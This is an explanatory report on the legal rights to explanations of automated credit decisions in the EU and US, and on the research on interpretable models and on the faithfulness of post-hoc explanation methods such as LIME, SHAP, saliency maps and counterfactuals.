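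The CJEU considered the other way of avoiding the articles in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit standing was very good. So either the explanation was wrong or it described a different calculation.

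The court ruled that Article 15 gives her a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually applied, in a form she can understand. A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or listing every step of the calculation, and it can't use the model's complexity as an excuse. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

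Trade secrets do not cancel the right either. A company that wants to keep something secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret, and the court found that EU law does not allow this.

The ruling does less to help the customer check whether an explanation is true. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had recommended that she receive the formula, her values for each factor and a year of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could test what the agency told her. The CJEU did not grant her that. It requires the explanation to be accurate, but she has to trust the agency unless an authority or court examines the calculation.

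### New EU rules in 2026

A newer law partly fills the gap that remains when a person takes part in the decision. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. When a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, applicants can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated part, give their own view, and request a review of the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects an applicant must say so without delay, and must also tell them about the automated processing and how to contest the result.

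The law is a directive, which requires member states to achieve a result but lets them choose how, as the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023) explains. Applicants therefore depend on their own country's legislation. States must apply their new rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a legal news site. If a country is late, its applicants generally can't enforce the directive against a private lender and must rely on the GDPR instead.

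The AI Act also has rules for credit scoring, which it classes as a high-risk use. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. This would help a small bank that buys a model from a vendor more than it would help the applicant. But the EU delayed these duties in July 2026, when it amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review reports that the duties for credit assessment moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to August 2028.

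Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that harms them, and of the decision's main elements. It is less clear whether this right is also delayed. The article is outside the chapter that sets out the duties for high-risk systems, but it depends on that chapter to define which systems are high-risk. The question matters little for loan applicants, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

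A separate omnibus may also amend the GDPR. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Articles 15 and 22 therefore remained in force in December 2026.

### The reasons that US lenders must give

US federal law has no general counterpart to Article 22, but since the 1970s it has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The notice must either state the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant they can ask for them. These rules apply whether a person or a model made the decision.

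A lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or didn't meet its internal standards. The reasons must refer to factors it actually considered. However, the official commentary on the rule says that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The commentary also says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

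The Fair Credit Reporting Act gives the applicant more rights if the lender used a report from a credit agency. The lender must name the agency and, if it used a credit score from that agency, disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

### What a refused applicant could obtain in December 2026

The applicant in the invented example had a predicted risk just above the lender's limit of 20 per cent. In the EU, the applicant could ask which data the lender had used and how. To answer well, the lender would name income, debt and postcode, and add that the applicant would have passed with about 1,800 less debt or about 2,200 more income. The lender would also have to mention that the same person would have passed at the other address. With a more complex model, it is harder to establish whether such an answer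 reflects what the model did.

The applicant could then correct wrong data, argue against the decision and have a person review it. A GDPR request is normally free, and the lender usually has a month to answer. The applicant has no right to the loan and probably no right to see the model's weights. If the lender says it can't explain the decision because of a trade secret, the applicant can complain to the data protection authority, but this may take years. The complainant in the Dun & Bradstreet case won a final judgment in October 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

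In the United States, the same applicant would get a short list of reasons, perhaps "debt relative to income" and "place of residence". They would get it sooner and with less effort than an explanation in the EU, but the lender wouldn't have to say how much less debt would have been enough. If the debt figure came from a faulty credit report, the applicant could have the credit agency investigate it and then reapply. Neither federal law entitles them to have a person at the lender reconsider the refusal.

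## Can models be made simple enough to read?

When a lender explains why its model rejected an application, the applicant usually has to trust that the explanation describes what the model did. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that for decisions that can seriously harm people, developers should use interpretable models, whose computation a person can follow directly, instead of building opaque models that need explaining afterwards.

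Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. If the imitation were perfect, a lender could use it instead of the original. If it agrees with the original on 90 per cent of applicants, it is wrong about the original's decisions on the rest, and applicants cannot tell which group they are in.

Complicated models also lead their users to make mistakes. COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of these, roughly 70 per cent of defendants will have at least one error in their file. Rudin adds that COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to weigh that themselves, but a judge who can't see inside the program may not know that it leaves this out.

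### What an interpretable model looks like

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top until one applies. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, present a program called CORELS that learns such lists. From records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, it learned this one for predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years:

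1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

It looks like a rule of thumb that somebody made up, but CORELS chose it by searching for the list with the lowest value of

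share of past cases the list gets wrong + *λ* × number of rules

Here *λ* is the penalty for each rule. If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are too many possible lists to check one by one, so CORELS discards whole families of lists once it can show that none of them will beat the best one so far. At the end, it can prove that no better list can be built from its set of conditions.

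A points score is even easier to use, and doctors have relied on such scores for decades. Here is a version of the loan model, with invented points:

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Debt of 10,000 or more | +1 |
| Debt of 30,000 or more | +1 more |
| Income below 30,000 | +1 |
| Income of 60,000 or more | −1 |
| Home in the higher-risk postcode | +1 |

| Total points | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
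|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

The applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000 gets one point for debt, none for income and one for the postcode. Two points mean a risk of 27 per cent, above the lender's limit of 20. At the other address, the applicant would have one point and a risk of 12 per cent. The logistic regression gave 21 and 13 per cent, so the two models lead to the same decisions here. The applicant can now add up the score in their head, and will notice the point for the postcode and perhaps object to it.

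The points system is coarser than the logistic regression. With the same income and postcode, someone who owes 10,000 and someone who owes 29,000 both get two points, whereas the logistic regression puts their risks at 14 and 30 per cent. The points system also makes it harder for our applicant to get below the limit. Under the logistic regression they needed about 1,800 less debt, but now they need to cut their debt from 20,000 to below 10,000.

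A lender could get such a score by rounding the weights of a logistic regression, but Rudin warns that rounding tends to make the score less accurate. She prefers RiskSLIM, a program that searches directly for the best whole-number weights between −10 and 10 and, like CORELS, penalizes each item it includes.

An additive model avoids the coarseness by giving each variable a curve of its own:

*z* = constant + *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debt) + *f*₃(postcode)

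The model turns *z* into a probability just as the logistic regression does, and training fits the functions *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ to the data. If the functions are straight lines, the model is a logistic regression, and if they go up and down in whole steps, it is a points score. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes that the scorecards common in credit risk have this additive form. A person can read the model from one graph per variable and might see, for instance, that debt hardly matters below a threshold but matters a lot above it. But the model can't learn that a missed payment means less on a rarely used card unless developers add a term for that pair of variables.

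### The argument that accuracy need not suffer

Rudin argues that a model does not have to be complicated to be accurate, at least when every column in the data is already meaningful, as in a loan file. Many developers assume the opposite, which Rudin calls a myth.

Angelino and colleagues tested it on the Florida records. They divided the records into ten parts and tested a rule list on each part after learning it from the other nine. On average, the rule lists were right in 66.5 per cent of cases and COMPAS in 66.0 per cent, which is no real difference given a standard deviation of about two points between the tests. COMPAS, which is also at the centre of a dispute about racial bias, is not a very strong benchmark, because experts designed it by hand. But the rule lists also did as well as random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

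Rudin's example from lending is a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, whose organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Her team entered an interpretable additive model instead and won one of the prizes. She reports that the interpretable and opaque models performed equally well.

She explains such results with the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on things no loan file contains, such as a later illness. This noise limits how accurate any model can be, and *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that it also lets many different models come close to that limit. When enough models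 come that close, some of them are probably simple.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, prove a version of this, but only under certain assumptions. An important one, described in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), is that every complicated model has a simpler one close to it. That assumption may not hold for a particular dataset, and even when a good simple model exists, finding it can take a lot of computation.

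Equally accurate models can also disagree about individuals. One may put our applicant above the lender's limit and another below it. Rudin welcomes this because it lets experts pick the model that makes most sense to them. It is less reassuring for the applicant, whose loan then depends on which of the equally accurate models the experts pick.

### What newer benchmarks show

As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests that the Rashomon set is large if several very different algorithms do about equally well on the data. In lending, they still roughly do. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data. A model's score is how often it rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The best model,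 TabPFN-3, scored 0.764, and the best conventional method, CatBoost, which adds up many decision trees, scored 0.750.

TabPFN-3 is a tabular foundation model, a kind that did not exist when Rudin wrote. Its developers train it in advance on a vast number of artificial tables, and it then makes predictions about a new table from labelled examples, without changing its weights. This approach helps most when data are scarce. In a separate test with only 750 borrowers per dataset, it scored 0.700, against 0.677 for CatBoost and 0.673 for logistic regression. But logistic regression predicted the overall default rate more accurately, missing it by an average of 0.08 percentage points across the 14 datasets. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on every dataset, by an average of 1.42 points, though a lender can correct for that afterwards.

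Baesens and colleagues left out modern additive models, but the TabArena benchmark includes one, the Explainable Boosting Machine. TabArena covers 51 datasets from many fields and rates methods by their wins against each other, as in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on that model, a lead of 400 points means that a method should win 91 per cent of the time. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, print the ranking of 99 methods as it stood in late October 2026, which includes these:

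| Method | Interpretable? | Rating | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | No | 1,957 | 4% |
| CatBoost, tuned | No | 1,389 | 17% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned | Yes | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest, default settings | No | 1,000 | 28% |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes | 949 | 35% |

The additive model does fairly well against the kinds of opaque model Rudin had in mind. It is ahead of the random forest, though CatBoost should beat it on about 73 per cent of datasets, usually by a modest margin. The newest foundation models beat it almost every time.

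Averages also obscure how much the gap between interpretable and opaque models varies by dataset. In a comparison in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression scored 0.701 and the opaque method XGBoost scored 0.716 on one dataset, but on another they scored 0.358 and 0.974. Developers also can't easily tell in advance which interpretable method will suit their data. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tried 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default.

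Rudin objects that benchmarks of this kind hold the data fixed. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from records going back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading their models, finding mistakes in the records and trying again. This is a good reason to start with an interpretable model, but a lender could use one to clean up its data and then train an opaque model on the result.

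Rudin proposes that for some high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. On the recent evidence, many lenders could avoid such a rule by showing that their opaque model performs slightly better. Her weaker proposal seems more useful. It would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to also report how accurate interpretable methods are. A regulator could then judge whether a gain of one or two points is worth the opacity. It may be, since small improvements in prediction can mean loans for many people.

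### Lipton's objections to the word "interpretable"

All this assumes that people can tell an interpretable model when they see one. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objects that the word covers several properties that do not always go together:

- *Simulatability*: a person can work through the whole computation in a reasonable time.
- *Decomposability*: every input, weight and step has a meaning that a person can grasp.
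- *Algorithmic transparency*: people understand the training procedure, and can prove, for example, that it will always arrive at the same solution.

The points score for loans has the first two properties. Burrell's spam filter is decomposable, because each weight belongs to a word, but few people would add up seventy weights by hand to check one e-mail. Anyone can follow a single rule, but a list of a thousand may be harder to understand than a small neural network. Lipton concludes that no type of model is interpretable in itself, whether a linear model, a rule list or a decision tree.

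To match a neural network's performance, developers often have to give a linear model heavily processed inputs, and then its weights no longer refer to anything familiar. Even a weight on a familiar input can mislead. Lipton points out that vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes age and immune disorders.

Rudin agrees that there is no all-purpose definition of interpretability and that each field has to find its own. For tabular data, she suggests keeping the number of terms small, because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. She also describes a way around Lipton's point about length. A lender could use hundreds of rules, each enough for a refusal, such as "at least four bad past trades". A refused applicant would then need to see only the rule that applied. That rule explains the decision to the applicant,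 but a regulator still has to judge all the rules together.

Outsiders don't benefit from an interpretable model if its owner keeps it secret, and owners have a reason to do so, since people can game a model they understand. Lipton notes that FICO, which chose logistic regression partly because it is interpretable, scores people on things they can manipulate. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming more likely to repay. Rudin replies that a score people can game is badly designed, and that raising one's score should require becoming a better borrower. That is a sensible aim, but lenders have to rely on facts they can observe, and applicants can manipulate many of those.

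### Images and language

A rule list takes facts as input, so it can't work directly from the pixels of a photograph. For images, Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of clay-colored sparrows in the training pictures. It is about as accurate as the ordinary network it is based on. People can see which parts it matched, but it is harder to explain why those parts were rated as similar, because a neural network still computes the similarity.

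Interpretable models are even harder to build for language, and none of the leading chatbots runs on one. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of language models, finds that models built to be interpretable typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each artificial neuron therefore had few connections, and the part of the network responsible for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability.

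One such task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, single or double. The researchers traced the whole mechanism, which has 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. When the researchers froze everything outside this mechanism at its average value, the model could still do the task.

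They also used their understanding to predict a mistake. A model judged how deeply a list was nested inside other lists by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal. The model did fail on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A follow-up paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

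These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and each mechanism took a researcher about a day to work out. Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones, but hope to bring them to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020.

The company Guide Labs has a cheaper approach. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its model Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion weights and a layer of named concepts just before the output. The company drew up a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label the training text. Much as in an additive model, the score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from concepts and a remainder that the named concepts don't cover. Developers can change what the model writes by turning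 a concept up or down.

Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the loss in performance from adding concepts did not grow with model size. If that holds for much larger models, the loss would be bearable, but so far the evidence comes from the company itself and covers only models with up to 8 billion weights. The exact sum also covers only the last step. The layers that determine which concepts apply to a text, which contain most of the weights, are an ordinary opaque network.

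## Do after-the-fact explanations show how a model decided?

A lender can explain an opaque model's decision with a second program, which examines the finished model and produces a *post-hoc explanation* of one output. The explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model behaves for that input. How sensible an explanation sounds doesn't show whether it is faithful, because the model may have relied on something absurd. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, interpret the US rules on refusal notices as legally requiring faithful explanations.

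### A simple formula around one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a method called LIME, which imitates the model only in the neighbourhood of one case. For an applicant who earns 40,000 and owes 20,000, it works like this:

1. Make up a few thousand similar applications by varying the income and debt at random.
2. Get the model's prediction for each of them.
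3. Fit a linear formula to these predictions, giving more weight to the applications most like the real one.
4. Report the formula's largest coefficients as the explanation.

For the logistic regression that put this applicant's risk at 21 per cent, LIME would report that each extra 1,000 of debt adds about 0.8 percentage points and each extra 1,000 of income subtracts about 0.7. This is a good description because the regression's curve is almost straight over such small changes. But an opaque model's risk estimate might jump at a debt of 22,000. A straight line can't show the jump, and the coefficient for debt would depend on how widely LIME varied the debt. A second run, with different random applications, may also give different coefficients. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

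### Dividing the risk between income and debt

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows from game theory. A Shapley value is a player's share of a team's winnings, based on what that player adds to the team. In SHAP the players are the features, meaning the facts about the applicant, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. The share of feature *j* is

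*Φ*ⱼ = sum over all sets *J* without *j* of [ |*J*|! × (*d* − |*J*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*J* and *j*) − *v*(*J*) ]

Here *d* is the number of features and |*J*| is the number in the set *J*. The value *v*(*J*) is the model's average prediction when the features in *J* have the applicant's values and the others have baseline values. The second bracket is what *j* adds once the features in *J* are in place. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *J* come before *j*, so the formula averages what *j* adds over every ordering.

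Suppose a model predicts a risk of 0.10 for someone with neither low income nor high debt, 0.20 with low income alone, 0.30 with high debt alone and 0.60 with both. For an applicant with both, adding low income first raises the predicted risk by 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, and adding it second raises the risk by 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30. Low income's share is the average, 0.20. High debt adds 0.20 if it is added first and 0.40 if it is added second, so its share is 0.30. The two shares sum to 0.50, the whole difference between 0.10 and 0.60.

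These figures hide how the two factors interact. Separately, low income adds 0.10 and high debt adds 0.20, which would bring the risk only to 0.40. The remaining 0.20 arises because the applicant has both, and SHAP gives half of it to each. A second model, in which the factors simply add up, gets exactly the same explanation:

| | Model with interaction | Model without interaction |
|---|---|---|
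| Risk with neither factor | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Risk with low income alone | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Risk with high debt alone | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Risk with both | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| SHAP share of income | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SHAP share of debt | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the lender refuses everyone above 0.20, an applicant who pays off the debt will get the loan under the first model but not under the second. The applicant can't tell from the SHAP shares which of the two models the lender has.

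The same thing could happen with real refusal notices. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons for a notice by their Shapley shares, and the bank applied for a patent on the procedure. Shanklin and colleagues describe a case in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the model's score *z* by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, regardless of the other factors. The Shapley shares split the 4 equally between the first two factors, giving them 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower *z* by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. If the lender's record of the applicant's credit use is wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

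The shares also depend on the baseline. A lender can compare the applicant with the average applicant, a very strong one or one who barely passed. Shanklin and colleagues favour the last for refusal notices because it shows where the applicant fell short of the standard for approval.

*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that only one way of dividing the prediction among the features satisfies certain reasonable conditions. But the number of sets *J* doubles with each added feature, and 20 features have more than a million combinations. Programs therefore approximate the shares, often by assuming that the features are independent, which income and debt usually aren't.

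### Testing the maps that explain pictures

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers developed variants. Guided backpropagation drops the negative values as it works back through the network. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between that pixel's values in the two images.

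Many of these maps look convincing, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a map's appearance is a poor guide to whether it explains the model's decision. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, working back from the output through 17 blocks of layers and recomputing the maps after each block. The damaged network could no longer recognise a bird, so a map that explained the recognition should have changed.

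In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they matched more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network has only memorised the training images and does no better than chance on new ones. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradients and GradCAM, which highlights larger regions, passed both tests. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result, as the bird's outline remained visible but the signs of the values, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against "bird", were soon scrambled. Some of the maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using any model.

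*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results of the original tests depend on the task. When images contained more than one object but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed the test by highlighting that object. The original tests still show that a plausible map is no evidence of faithfulness, but not that the method is useless everywhere.

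Researchers still have no correct answers to check such maps against. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that people can mark where an object is, but not which evidence the model used. If a network recognises ships by the water around them, a faithful map highlights the water rather than the ship. Researchers often instead delete the highlighted pixels and measure how far the model's score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, reports that the results depend on how many pixels the tester changes at a time and what replaces them.

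### Methods that disagree

Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 21 had often seen the explanations conflict. One data scientist recalled a refused loan where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against.

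The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, a version of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on criminal records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, which has 20 features, compared with seven in the criminal records. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, but Integrated Gradients and another gradient method produced almost unrelated rankings of individual pixels.

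Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 25 researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. The participants chose SHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it. Some preferred a method for its theory or because it was newer, and others picked the explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky here because people often consult an explanation to check whether the model is doing something unexpected.

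Some of this disagreement is harmless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a conflict between two methods is informative only if they compute the same quantity from the same baseline, and that the most commonly reported conflicts don't meet this condition. For an applicant with very little debt, for example, the gradient for debt is positive because more debt would raise the risk. The SHAP share is negative because this applicant's below-average debt lowers the risk compared with the baseline. Both values are correct, but they measure different things. *GRANITE* (2026) similarly traces disagreements to how methods fill in missing features and handle interactions, and looks for groups of cases in which the explanations agree.

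*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tried training the model itself so that explanation methods would agree about it. This spares engineers some confusion, but two methods can agree and still both be wrong.

### What a SHAP value leaves open

People often want to use SHAP values to tell what a model would predict if one feature were slightly different. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP values can be no better than guesswork for this purpose.

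The theorem covers every method that is *complete* and *linear*, which includes SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on its own function. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes some cases outside that range.
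- The model may be any of a rich class of functions, including ones made of several straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks satisfy this, but linear models do not.

Under these assumptions, a feature can have any share, however the model behaves near the applicant, because the share depends partly on cases far away. Suppose an applicant earns 40,000 and the baseline is 30,000. If the model predicts a lower risk at 40,000 than at 30,000, SHAP credits the applicant's income with lowering the risk. But a small rise in pay from 40,000 could increase the predicted risk.

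Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test in which someone uses a feature's share in the explanation to decide whether the model reacts to small changes in that feature. If their rule has at least an 80 per cent chance of being right for every model that reacts, it has at most a 20 per cent chance of being right for some model that doesn't. A person who ignored the explanation and said "it reacts" at random 80 per cent of the time would do just as well.

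This is a worst case, and explanations might be more reliable for the models that lenders actually train. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They raised and lowered features by up to 10 per cent of their range and compared the networks' actual responses with the explanations. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients, which the theorem doesn't cover, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

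Their remedy is to skip the explanation and query the model repeatedly. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to test whether a model reacts to any of ten features. The check never raises a false alarm and catches more than 90 per cent of real reactions, provided there is a known limit on how fast the output can change. A lender could easily run that many queries, but an applicant who sees only one decision could not.

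### The nearest application that would have passed

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision, such as "you would have got the loan with 1,800 less debt". A program finds one by searching for the smallest change to the application that reverses the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) says such explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future. The EU's highest court suggested a similar kind of explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

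The advice is sound for the logistic regression, because reducing the debt further always lowers the risk. But a model with hundreds of trees may approve the applicant at a debt of exactly 18,200 and refuse them again at 18,000. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in general in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour of the model on other cases that the prediction alone does not rule out.

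SHAP, gradients and ordinary counterfactuals are provably uninformative if the model could be arbitrarily complex. For example, a decision tree of unlimited depth can produce a given explanation for one applicant and still treat any finite list of other applicants in any way. No finite number of explanations solves this problem. A counterfactual is informative if it is guaranteed to be the *smallest* change that would get the application approved, because then the model must refuse every application closer to the original. But the programs in use search by shortcuts, which don't guarantee that they find the smallest change.

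The explanations become informative again once the recipient knows that the model is simple enough, for instance that its tree has at most a certain depth or that its output changes only slowly. This partly supports Rudin's case for interpretable models. For opaque models, it suggests supplying a guarantee with the explanation. The lender might state that it tested every debt from zero to 18,200 and that all would have passed.

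The result is less damaging than it sounds, because it considers only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Real models have limited depth, and a loan officer may learn something from an explanation that only makes one behaviour more likely than another. But an explanation can be informative in this sense and still tell people very little. Günther and colleagues consider informativeness a minimum requirement.

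### Explanations that change with the model

Even an accurate explanation can depend on chance differences in training. When two features are closely related, such as salary and monthly deposits, one trained model may rely mostly on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the feature SHAP ranked highest changed in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. The paper proves that when features are closely related, no ranking based on a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Averaging each feature's share over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves related features tied. That may suit a scientist who wants to know which factors matter in general, but a refused applicant wants to know about the model that refused them.

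Explanations also depend on the type of model. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models on 24 datasets and found that even those with the same predictions could get quite different explanations, especially if one was built from trees and the other was linear. These explanations may all be faithful, since the models may really work differently. A faithful list of reasons for a loan decision may therefore reflect the lender's choice of model as much as anything about the applicant. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the paper on Steerling-8B, likewise concludes that faithful post-hoc explanations can still be arbitrary. It adds that such methods can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training does nothing to ensure that they do.

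### Deciding what counts as faithful

Researchers have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they measure faithfulness indirectly, and their measures conflict. One test removes the features that an explanation names and checks whether the prediction changes. Another keeps only those features and checks whether the prediction stays the same. For example, a model might refuse any applicant with low income or high debt. If an applicant has both, the explanation "low income" fails the first test because the high debt would still lead to a refusal. It passes the second because low income alone is enough for a refusal.

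Shanklin and colleagues compared eight measures of faithfulness and argue that none is the correct one. To be faithful, an explanation must make a true claim about the model, but a list of features alone doesn't specify what it claims. "Low income" could mean that low income was enough for the refusal or that the refusal depended on it. The measure should therefore suit how the explanation will be used. An applicant deciding what to change needs to know what the refusal depended on, and would be misled by an explanation that was true only in the first sense.

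Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose judging explanations by their consistency instead. Each method must first be robust on its own, giving similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for different ones. Guided backpropagation failed to give different explanations when it produced the same map for a trained network and a randomised one. If several methods pass, their explanations of the same decision must then agree, but not about everything regardless of the case.

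These criteria are useful for rejecting bad methods. Schuster and Boge acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, and they haven't tested how well it predicts correctness. The first rule can also fail near a cut-off. If two applicants whose debts differ by 100 fall on either side of a jump in the model's output, a faithful method should explain their results differently.

### What partial explanations are good for

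Defenders of post-hoc explanations can accept most of this criticism, because few uses require a description of the whole computation. An engineer looking for faults needs only a possible fault to check. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a model that sorted online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 92.4 per cent accuracy. LIME, which tested how the prediction changed when different words were removed, showed that the model relied on quirks of the dataset that wouldn't appear elsewhere. If LIME had been wrong, an engineer would have lost only a few hours checking. Günther and colleagues also accept such uses.

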